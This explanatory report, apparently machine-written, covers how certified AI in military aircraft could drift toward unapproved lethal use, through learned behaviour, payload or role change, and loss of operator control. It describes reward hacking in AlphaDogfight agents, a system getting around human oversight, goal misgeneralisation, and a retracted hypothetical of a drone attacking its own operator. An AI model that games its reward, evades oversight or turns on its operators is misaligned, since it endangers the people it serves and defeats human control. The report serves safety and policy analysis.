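# Keeping certified AI in military aircraft from acquiring unintended lethal behaviour

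## What does certification cover in a military aircraft, and what would drift toward lethality mean?

Airworthiness certification is an authority's finding that crews can operate an aircraft design safely within stated limits. A military aircraft may carry weapons, so other officials must also decide whether the law allows each weapon and whether the aircraft may use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates these decisions because aircraft now carry software that flies, searches, tracks and plans, and much of it would serve a rescue as well as an attack. The US Department of Defense has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of these projects, whose tools identify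 targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions, among other tasks. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

A hypothetical unarmed reconnaissance drone serves as an example here. Its equipment is ordinary: a daylight camera, an infrared camera, a radio link to an operator on the ground, and a mounting point under each wing for an extra sensor pod. The operator marks a moving object, such as a truck or a person. A neural network then keeps the camera on that object, predicts where it will reappear if it passes behind a building, and computes its position on the map. The air force uses the drone to watch roads and look for downed pilots, and nobody has approved it to hurt anyone.

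### The three approvals

US rules are public and detailed, so they show most clearly who decides what. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), each military department has an airworthiness authority, a general, an admiral or a civilian equivalent, who assesses aircraft and issues approvals. The organisation that runs the process must be independent enough of the acquisition programme and operational pressure to judge objectively. An assessment records the aircraft's configuration, its operating limits and anything else a crew needs to operate it safely. The aircraft must be approved before it flies, and someone senior must accept the remaining safety risks. For a drone, the assessment may not need to cover risk to aircrew, but it still covers risks to people on the ground, property and the environment. If there is too little time for an assessment, commanders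 may still fly missions with practical measures to reduce the risk.

The same policy counts any weapons on the aircraft as part of the "air system", so airworthiness engineers consider how a missile loads the wing, shifts the centre of gravity and separates from the aircraft. Airworthiness means that a given configuration can take off, fly and land safely within approved usage limits. A missile that separates cleanly but kills the wrong person does not make the aircraft less airworthy, and the policy has no provision on the choice of targets.

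Permission to carry and use a weapon involves both safety and policy. Weapons safety engineers assess whether the weapon could arm, fire or detonate without a command. In the US services, standing boards such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examine that risk. They are not responsible for judging whether a properly commanded shot is wise.

Higher officials handle the policy half. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires three of them to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them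 for fielding. Before development they check, among other things, that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask for further input, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to non-targets. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the phrase about human judgment does not mean that such weapons operate with a human in the loop, that is, with a person who approves each engagement.

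Directive 3000.09 explicitly excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a tracker that sends its output straight to an armed aircraft might need a policy review even if its own drone never carries a weapon. The 2023 directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's general dictionary and does not settle whether such software counts.

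In a legal review, lawyers assess whether armed forces could lawfully use the weapon. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, date the US practice to 1974, when it began as a matter of policy; a departmental directive on acquisition now requires it. The heads of the military departments must ensure that lawyers carry out the review, and the department's General Counsel coordinates it for weapons that go to the senior officials. Many other states owe a similar review under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined. A favourable review does not make any particular attack lawful, because that depends on who is near the target at the time. Lawyers also cannot establish from a description of a weapon that it will behave as described. Wood and Hamilton assign that task to test and evaluation, a separate process that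 establishes a weapon's actual capabilities and limits, and they note that legal and policy reviewers draw on the same underlying evidence.

Each of these approvals starts from the aircraft's stated purpose, which for the drone is reconnaissance. The airworthiness authority assesses a camera platform, the senior policy officials never see it, and the weapons lawyers ordinarily have no weapon to review. This division of labour is sensible as long as the drone does only reconnaissance. If it later takes part in the use of force, it will have had neither a weapons approval nor a legal review.

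### What an authority approves

The technical term for this account is the system's intended function, meaning what its specification sets it to do and the authority has approved it to do, and under what conditions. The intended function of the drone's tracker might be to keep the camera on an object the operator has marked and report the object's position to within twenty metres, by day, from heights between 500 and 3,000 metres. This function does not include aiming a weapon.

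Directive 3000.09 repeats the Pentagon's 2020 principle that its AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses throughout its service life. However, NPR reports that four of the ten officials in the GAO survey said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's later tenets for responsible AI. Those tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

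The certification basis follows from the intended function. It lists the agreed criteria and standards that a particular aircraft must meet, and the methods of showing compliance. US authorities take their design criteria, where applicable, from a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. For the drone, one item on the list might require the wing to carry a certain load, shown by a ground test. Another might require the aircraft to return on its own after losing its radio link, shown by a flight test.

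How strictly a fault is treated under the certification basis depends on the use the engineers had in mind. The twenty-metre error is a nuisance to an operator watching a road, who can zoom out, but the same error in a bomb's coordinates can put the bomb on the house next door. An engineer assessing the tracker for reconnaissance will correctly rate the error as minor. The problem arises if the software is then put to another use and keeps that rating without a new assessment. Under Department of Defense airworthiness policy, one part of the department must address any gaps in configuration, flight profile, intended use and operating environment before relying on another's approval. This safeguard works only if somebody declares that the use has changed.

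A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It starts with a claim, such as that the drone will not endanger people under its flight path beyond an agreed level of risk. It then splits that claim into smaller ones (the engine is reliable enough, the tracker cannot steer the aircraft out of its assigned airspace) until each rests on a test, an analysis or a record of service. British military aviation relies heavily on safety cases, while US practice leans more on compliance with criteria and on formal risk assessment. In both traditions the conclusion depends heavily on the given use, so an assessment of the risk that a drone will fall on people provides no evidence about whether it might attack the wrong target.

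### Components that learn

Traditional assurance was developed for software that people write. The drone's autopilot, for example, holds its altitude by a formula that an engineer can read and check. The tracker is a learned component. Its developers used many hours of video in which people had marked the moving objects, and a training program adjusted a network's parameters until its output matched the marks, so no one wrote a rule for what counts as a truck. In *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, a master's thesis from Munich, Capdevila Llompart (2023) gives this data-driven behaviour as an example of what strains conventional certification, and finds that military aviation has lagged behind civil aviation in updating its rules. Military systems also raise issues that airliners don't, such as target identification and weapon integration.

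A frozen model is a learned component whose parameters do not change after installation. The drone's tracker is frozen, so the network that flies in October is the one the authority examined in March. An adaptive model keeps learning in service. If the tracker adjusted its parameters after every sortie, no authority would have tested the network flying in October.

Freezing a model helps, but it does not solve the whole problem. A frozen tracker can still behave in unforeseen ways when it meets something absent from its training, such as a snowfield or a column of tractors. Air forces also have good reason to replace frozen models. Wood and Hamilton observe that fielded models benefit from retraining on current data from the theatre of operations. Even small changes to a dataset or training process can significantly shift a large model's behaviour, and testing one version may take longer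 than building the next. For weapons, the Department of Defense directive adds to the pressure for quick updates by requiring tests to confirm that autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This requirement has a safety purpose, since users should be able to correct unintended behaviour promptly. Still, after a series of replacements a few weeks apart, a frozen model can differ from the original as much as an adaptive one would.

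A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions under which it has been designed and shown to work. Aviation took the term from automated driving. The tracker's domain might include people walking alone and vehicles in dry, open country in daylight, but not snow, crowds or cities at night. For a learned component, the domain has to describe what the sensor will see, and older airworthiness language helps little with that. The US policy defines an operating environment by such things as temperature, loads, moisture, the electromagnetic spectrum, maintenance and ground handling. The list is open-ended, so an authority could add terrain and crowds, but only if it thought to do so.

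Even a well-defined operating domain does not specify what the system is for. A tracker that follows a truck across dry steppe at noon is within its domain whether its images go to a rescue team or a gun battery.

### The US definitions

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

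These definitions overlap, because "autonomous" depends on what a weapon can do and "semi-autonomous" on what someone intends it to do. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review as long as nobody intends any of its modes to work autonomously. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons in the field could operate with full autonomy and are classed as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. It gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage.

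A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. Just Security considers a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive, and finds it uncertain whether they may then hunt for the individual tanks. The operator selected the formation, but it no longer exists.

Directive 3000.09 also lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself while an operator keeps control over the choice of targets. They include acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, and timing the shot. The reconnaissance drone already performs some of this work. Tracking is dual-use, meaning here that it serves both lethal and non-lethal purposes (in export control, the term refers to goods with civil and military uses). The directive defines target selection as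 the identification of a target "for engagement", and only that purpose distinguishes it from what the drone does when it picks out a truck to film.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive calls for designers to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. This standard permits more than the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything.

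This vocabulary may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, and later that month Wood and Hamilton were still working from the 2023 text. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other countries are not bound by the American terms, and the service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems.

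### Drift toward lethality

None of these official terms quite fits the case in which the reconnaissance drone begins to take part in killing. "Drift toward lethality" is a working phrase for it and does not come from the regulations. It means any path by which a system comes to apply force, or to decide on it, outside its approved role. Deciding belongs in the definition because a drone can settle who dies without carrying a weapon, if a missile battery fires on its tracks and nobody checks them. There are four routes:

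1. *Learned behaviour*: the tracker loses the marked truck behind a barn, locks on to a different one as its training has disposed it to do, and reports the new truck as the old.
2. *Change of software or payload*: an update adds a function that picks out objects without the operator, or a technician hangs a small munition from the mounting point under the wing.
3. *Change of role*: nothing on the aircraft changes, but a commander starts to send its live positions to an artillery unit as aiming points.
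4. *Loss of human authority*: the operator whose decision was supposed to come before any use of force loses the link, the time or the information to make it, and the system carries on.

Lethality that somebody intended and an authority approved is not drift, however autonomous the weapon. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security, but its makers built it to detect and destroy radar emitters. Objections to such weapons are objections to the decision to build and approve them. The air force could also put an armed version of the reconnaissance drone through a new airworthiness assessment, a weapons safety review, any policy review it needed and a legal review. Strikes within the limits of those approvals would then be part of the drone's role.

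Drift also differs from unintended engagement, although the two often coincide. Suppose an approved strike aircraft drops a guided bomb, the guidance fails, and the bomb hits a farmhouse. The engagement is unintended, but the aircraft hasn't drifted, because it was doing the job it was approved for. Now suppose a unit in the field straps a grenade under the reconnaissance drone and hits the trench it was aiming at. This is drift, but it doesn't count as an unintended engagement because the directive's test is whether the target was what commanders and operators meant to hit.

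## How could a system come to use force outside its approved role?

A learned component can act outside its approved role without anyone modifying it, because its developers specify only a measure of success and training determines the behaviour. The tracker on the hypothetical reconnaissance drone learned from video that people had labelled. Software that manoeuvres an aircraft or chooses tactics often learns by reinforcement instead, a method with a long record of producing behaviour that designers did not expect.

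### Tactics that nobody wrote down

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action in an environment, usually a simulation, which returns a new state and a numerical reward. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent repeats this until it has a policy, a rule mapping each state to an action, that collects as much reward as possible over a whole game. The designers write the reward and decide which actions are available, but they don't write the tactics.

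An agent rewarded only for winning has almost nothing to learn from when it starts training. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards during the fight, such as one for getting behind the opponent, a practice called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game. For their own agents, they relied on a curriculum of gradually harder fights in which each agent fought earlier copies of itself.

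In 2019 and 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a competition in which eight teams trained agents to fly a simulated F-16 in one-against-one gun fights. In August 2020 the agent from Heron Systems, a Maryland company, won the final and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. DeMay and colleagues, who studied the competition, attribute the agent's success to its aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the agent turned straight towards its enemy, fired, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules normally forbid human pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or to face off directly. The distance prevents accidents. It also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly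 into the debris and wreck the engine.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring, which helps explain the tactic of attacking head-on. An aircraft inflicted damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone ahead of its nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it rose from zero at 3,000 feet to one at 500. The formula does not account for the direction of the attack or for debris. A head-on shot therefore scores as much as a shot from behind at the same distance, and it is available sooner in a fight that starts on neutral terms.

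Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin built the runner-up, an agent that switched between three policies. One policy earned reward for sitting behind the opponent's tail. The other two earned reward for pointing the nose at the opponent, whichever way it was facing, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The team attributes these all-round attacks to the lack of a reward term for which way the opponent was facing, but the policies also differed in other ways, such as their starting positions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that term.

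These agents were meant to attack, so they did not drift in the full sense, but they broke a limit on how to attack that human pilots observe and their scoring did not include. The simulation also gave them the opponent's position and speed without sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues call this unrealistic, and a gun attack at such closing speeds depends heavily on data that precise.

Machine-learning agents have since flown a real jet, the X-62A, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and combat beyond visual range is the next step. Researchers already train agents for it in simulation. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous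 Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), pairs of simulated F-16s, each carrying six missiles, fight at long range. The learned policy replaces only the engagement software, which confines any unexpected behaviour to the part of the program that controls fighting. Collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base still run on code written by people.

### Rewards that miss their purpose

Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a loophole in its reward instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition in which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward (what the designer wanted). By that definition, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. In one of the paper's examples, a drone rewarded for coverage hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low.

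Reward hacking has persisted as models have improved. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand cases of unexpected solutions from the work of more than 100 researchers. In one case, a system got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task. They argue that large general-purpose models, which appear in the collection, can make the old failures worse. They chose cases that were surprising, so the collection shows that reward hacking occurs in many fields but provides little evidence of how often.

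*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that rewarding a means as if it were an end, even slightly, can produce severe misalignment. An environment is vulnerable if the agent can rarely reach the highly rewarding states but can often visit other states that are useful steps towards them and earn well below the average reward. A search drone's task might meet both conditions. Finding a downed pilot is rare, while keeping a moving object in view is easy and often a step towards finding the pilot. If the designers add a small bonus for keeping objects in view, the drone could end up following cattle instead of searching for the pilot. The paper leaves the question of how often this happens in real environments to later work.

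None of these failures can release a weapon by itself. A policy can select only actions engineers have connected to it, and the reconnaissance drone has no action that drops or fires anything. At worst, it could send false tracks to somebody else's weapon. On an armed aircraft, firing may be one of the available actions, in which case a loophole in the reward could lead the policy directly to fire.

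The best-known example is a simulation that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone whose task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. According to PolitiFact's account of the talk, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator who refused permission. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using. Hamilton later told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he added, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator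 in Air Force test*, one of the reports that spread the story, later carried the correction.

The rogue drone story is therefore no evidence that a military system has behaved this way. It is a coherent illustration of reward hacking, but it depends on several assumptions. The simulation would have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could hit. The drone would also have to be able to keep collecting reward after hitting them, and it would have to discover this by chance during training. Designers control all of these conditions, although the AlphaDogfight scoring shows how easily they can leave out a relevant penalty.

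### Goals that generalise wrongly

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Suppose an armed interceptor is trained in simulation to chase hostile drones, which are the fastest objects in the sky in nearly every scenario. Chasing hostile objects and chasing fast ones then earn almost the same reward, so training cannot easily separate the two goals. The difference may not show until a fast friendly aircraft appears.

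Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training allows it. Training usually aims for a high average reward across scenarios, so an agent loses almost no reward by failing in the rare scenarios that separate the two goals. An alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent earned and the best it could have earned. A scenario in which the interceptor chases a friend then counts heavily, however rare it is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training for average reward, even if training comes close to the optimum, but not when minimising worst-case regret.

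In the paper's experiments on simple grid worlds, the standard remedy of randomly varying the training environments did not prevent misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods resisted it better but did not always find the policy that the theory calls for. These methods are also limited to scenarios the simulator can produce, so situations that nobody built into it remain untested.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when developers retrain an agent for a new goal. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned only one goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. The researchers then put each agent into mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

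The agents' choices in these unfamiliar mazes were largely consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although the researchers had not intended this. After training on a second goal, the agents also kept some preference for features of the first, even features the second goal did not share. If large systems behave similarly, a policy trained on strike missions and then retrained for search and rescue could keep a tendency to seek out strike targets. Brown and Young call their setting a toy, and a maze with coloured crosses is very different from an aircraft. The experiment is evidence that retraining can fail to remove old goals, but weaker evidence that it will fail in any particular military system.

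All of this also applies to frozen models, because training makes a network's outputs good on the training examples but does little to constrain them on different kinds of input. Brown and Young tested their agents after training had ended, so the unexpected choices came from new mazes, not new learning. In flight, errors can also compound. If the reconnaissance drone turns to follow the wrong truck, its next image shows a place it would not otherwise have visited, which may be less like its training data.

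The hardware that runs a model can also change its behaviour. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one millionth on different types of graphics processor. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, and the differences built up enough to reverse the results of some fights. The team suspected differences in rounding, and dealt with the problem by cutting off decimal places during training. A frozen model may therefore fly differently after an air force moves it to a new processor than it did when the authority examined it.

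### A new payload or a new job

Changes to the aircraft itself take much less theory to explain. The US Air Force added missiles to the Predator, a reconnaissance drone. In March 2001, *Warplanes* (Cole, 2001) reported that an RQ-1A Predator was to fire three Hellfire missiles at stationary targets on a Nevada test range. The expected result was a "hunter-killer" that could wait over enemy positions for hours until a target appeared. The long endurance and cameras that made the aircraft suitable for reconnaissance were just as useful for finding and attacking targets.

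The plan raised a legal question under the Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered both conventional and nuclear warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A Predator takes off from the ground, carries no pilot and had a range within those limits, so once it carried a missile, it looked rather like a ground-launched cruise missile. The journalist Lopez reported at the time that the demonstration was on hold while Defense Department lawyers examined the question.

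The State Department objected to the project, according to Aerospaceweb's article *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A review board of defence and State Department officials eventually concluded that the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile was specific enough to exclude armed drones, but warned that such aircraft might fall under it in future. Russia has historically favoured a broad reading of the treaty that would have banned the Predator and its successor, the Reaper (Breaking Defense, 2018). The dispute lapsed when the treaty ended in August 2019, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* recorded that month.

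The United States began testing armed Predators in early 2001 and used them in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes an aircraft with two Hellfire missiles that attacked al-Qaeda targets there and in Yemen. It also asks how far other countries or terrorist groups might convert their own unarmed drones or light aircraft in the same way.

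The evidence for the arming of the Predator is very strong, but this was not drift as defined here, because the government meant to arm the aircraft and reviewed the legal question first. The case shows how little an airframe's original purpose limits its later use. The change raised a question under the treaty because of the aircraft's range and where it took off, and a drone with a range of 400 kilometres would not have raised it. A software change is even harder to notice, because an update that lets a tracker pick its own objects adds nothing to the aircraft that an inspector could see.

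A system's role can change without leaving a physical trace. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reports that in 2020 Turkish Bayraktar TB-2 drones, which can carry weapons, provided surveillance for the Tripoli government's offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, an eastern commander. It says that better intelligence made possible a war of attrition against Haftar's ground units. Self-propelled guns and rocket launchers supported the same offensive. The Panel does not trace any particular shell to a drone's coordinates or indicate that the surveillance went beyond what anyone had approved. The case shows that surveillance and killing can be stages of one operation. It is a short step, but still an inference, to say that an unarmed drone approved only for reconnaissance could become part of such an operation.

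### When the operator drops out

A weapon that depends on a radio link needs a rule for what to do when it loses the link. It can return or abort, continue towards a target the operator has already chosen, or look for a target by itself. Militaries have good reason to want weapons that can continue to a chosen target, since an enemy can jam the link. In Ukraine's strikes on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets, but the drones could adjust their path after losing the signal, according to Just Security. Letting a weapon look for a target by itself is a much bigger step, because the operator has made no decision about the particular person or vehicle it hits.

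The best-known claim that a weapon took this step concerns the Kargu-2, a small drone from the Turkish company STM that can circle over an area and then dive onto a target. In its account of the Libyan offensive, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said users had programmed these weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

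News reports presented the passage as a possible first. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said the incident would mark the debut of "killer robots" if confirmed. The passage supports less than that. The word "or" leaves open which kind of drone made which attack, and "remotely" suggests that an operator may have been involved. The sentence about programming describes what the weapons could do. The Panel does not identify in this account any particular strike that a Kargu-2 carried out without an operator, or any person it killed. The Panel does list the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya, which it attributes to Turkey, as an embargo violation, so there is much better evidence that the weapon was in Libya than of how anyone used it.

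STM disputes that the Kargu-2 acted autonomously. According to Just Security, the company says a human operator is meant to carry out the weapon's precision strikes from start to finish. If that is the approved role and the autonomous attacks took place, they went beyond it. But if a commander knowingly switched on an autonomous mode, the operator did not lose authority by accident. Russia deployed another weapon, the V2U, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and its makers reportedly designed it to find and attack targets without a communications link, so such attacks would be intended.

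Operators can also lose control while sitting at the console. Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, has a much better documented record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than the Kargu-2 has in Libya. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot had no assigned air defence role in that war, although it could defend itself against missiles that home in on radar.

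Patriot nevertheless fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) identifies them as a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Patriot had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, a battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. The board also describes a US aircraft firing on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

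The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the batteries went to Iraq on the assumption that they would face heavy missile attacks, which leave little time to deliberate. The protocol and training made sense for such attacks, but the batteries instead faced nine missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

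Even a very reliable classifier makes some mistakes over millions of observations. If each of about 60 Patriot units could in principle observe each of the 41,000 flights, there were almost 2.5 million opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three false alarms, which is significant compared with only nine real missiles. The actual error rate is unknown, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements.

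Other safeguards failed at the same time. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system by which friendly aircraft identify themselves performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. Batteries had weak connections to other radars and sometimes even to their own headquarters. An operator who doubted the software therefore had little to check it against. The board also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so nobody can say how much automation and trust each contributed. The Army's own researchers pointed to both. According to the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, they criticised "undisciplined automation" of Patriot's control functions and called for a fresh look at how much expertise its operators need.

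The shootdowns were unintended engagements, but it is less clear whether they were also drift, since Patriot arguably did its approved job on objects it had wrongly classified. On balance the case belongs here, because procedures the Army had approved led to a loss of human authority that no one had ordered. Commanders had not assigned Patriot to shoot at aircraft, and the people who could have caught the error had neither the information nor the training to overrule the software.

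### Which routes have occurred

The clearest documented loss of human authority involved the Patriot missile system and occurred without a learned component. An autonomous attack by a Kargu-2 remains unproven. Militaries have also armed a reconnaissance aircraft and used drone surveillance to support ground offensives, but the documented examples were deliberate. They make an unapproved change of payload or role plausible, but they are not examples of one.

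Of these routes, learned behaviour has the best-understood mechanism but the least evidence from real use. Agents have adopted tactics that human pilots are forbidden to use in training, and have pursued the wrong goals in unfamiliar surroundings, but only in simulators and mazes. So far, it is only an inference from these results that a learned component could lead an approved military aircraft to use lethal force outside its approved role. No case is publicly known, but that is only modest reassurance, since militaries keep many of their investigations secret. The Defense Science Board, for example, published a summary of its Patriot findings, but the full report is classified.

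## Why is it hard to draw a line around a dual-use function?

Most of the functions an aircraft needs in an attack also help it look for a lost hiker or avoid a collision. If an attack needed functions that no other job needed, a rule against drift would be easy to write, because the authority could leave those functions out of the reconnaissance drone and certify the rest.

### A mission in seven functions

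On almost any mission, an aircraft detects an object, classifies it, tracks it, predicts where it will go and manoeuvres in response. A person or a program then decides what to do about the object, and the aircraft may release something. The table shows how these functions are used in four jobs.

| Function | Rescue | Collision avoidance | Reconnaissance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice a warm spot on a hillside | Notice another aircraft | Notice movement on a road | Notice movement on a road |
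| Classify | Person or sheep? | Aircraft or bird? | Truck or tractor? | Military or civilian truck? |
| Track | Follow the survivor | Follow the aircraft | Follow the truck | Follow the truck |
| Predict | Where will a drifting raft be in an hour? | How close will the aircraft come? | Where will the truck reappear? | Where will the truck be when the weapon arrives? |
| Manoeuvre | Circle overhead | Turn away | Keep the truck in view | Move within range |
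| Decide | Whom to help first | Whether to turn | What to film | Whether to use force |
| Release | Drop a life raft | Nothing | Nothing | Release a weapon |

Detection and tracking hardly change from one job to the next. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) find the search for disaster survivors similar enough to military surveillance that knowledge of how people work with robots carries over with little change. By contrast, using a surgical robot in a military hospital raises so many new problems that it needs fresh research.

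Classification depends more on the job, because a network trained to tell people from sheep cannot tell one truck from another until someone retrains it. An attacker also needs to know whether the people in the truck are combatants, which camera images often don't show. But reconnaissance crews want to know that too, so the ability to classify does not distinguish an attacker from an observer.

Even the release mechanism may be shared, since a rack that drops a life raft can also drop a weapon. Only the decision to use force differs in kind, and an inspector may not find it on the aircraft. In Talos, a British base-security project, Anduril's Lattice software uses towers, ground sensors and small drones to detect, classify and track intruders by itself, according to Janes. It then alerts operators and presents options "for mitigation or engagement". The tracking is the same whether the operator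 sends a guard to look or orders an intruding drone shot down.

### One estimate, two purposes

A small calculation shows how complete the overlap can be. Suppose an object is 3,000 metres ahead of the drone and 400 metres to one side, so its relative position is (3000, 400). Its relative velocity is (−200, 0) metres per second, which means that it closes at 200 metres per second and does not move sideways. After *t* seconds the distance between them is

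√((3000 − 200*t*)² + 400²).

The 400 stays constant, so the distance is smallest when 3000 − 200*t* = 0. The closest approach is therefore 400 metres, after 15 seconds.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 500 metres from other aircraft, and its software estimates that it will pass 400 metres from one. Collision-avoidance software would turn the drone to increase that distance, while an attacker would want to reduce it. Both need the estimate first, so a reviewer who reads only the code that produces it cannot tell which purpose it serves. The reviewer has to trace the result to whatever uses it next.

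The authority also cannot make the estimate safe by deliberately reducing its accuracy to hinder an attacker, because the drone would then miss some real collision risks. An error of 10 metres per second in the sideways velocity adds up to 150 metres over 15 seconds, so an object expected to pass at 400 metres might pass at about 250.

If the authority can't determine a function's purpose from the function alone, it has to draw its line around something else. It could regulate the equipment on the aircraft, the capabilities of the system, the powers of the people who command it, or the use its owners declare.

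### Physical equipment

Equipment is the easiest of these to inspect. The authority could approve the reconnaissance drone on condition that it carries no weapon, has covers bolted over the mounting points under its wings, and has no wiring for a release mechanism. A technician could check all this in a few minutes, and the condition would stop someone from casually attaching a munition.

A drone that carries no weapon can still help an armed aircraft. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023) describes an example. One of Anduril's small Altius-600 drones flew as a decoy while another company's drone, an Aerosonde with a sensor for radio signals, searched for air-defence radars. When the Aerosonde detected signals, Anduril's software tasked a "hunter-killer pair" to search further and gather precise targeting data.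 The pair was an Altius-600 with sensors and an Altius-600M, a version built as a munition. An inspector who examined the Aerosonde would have found a sensor and no weapon, even though its detections triggered the armed part of the mission.

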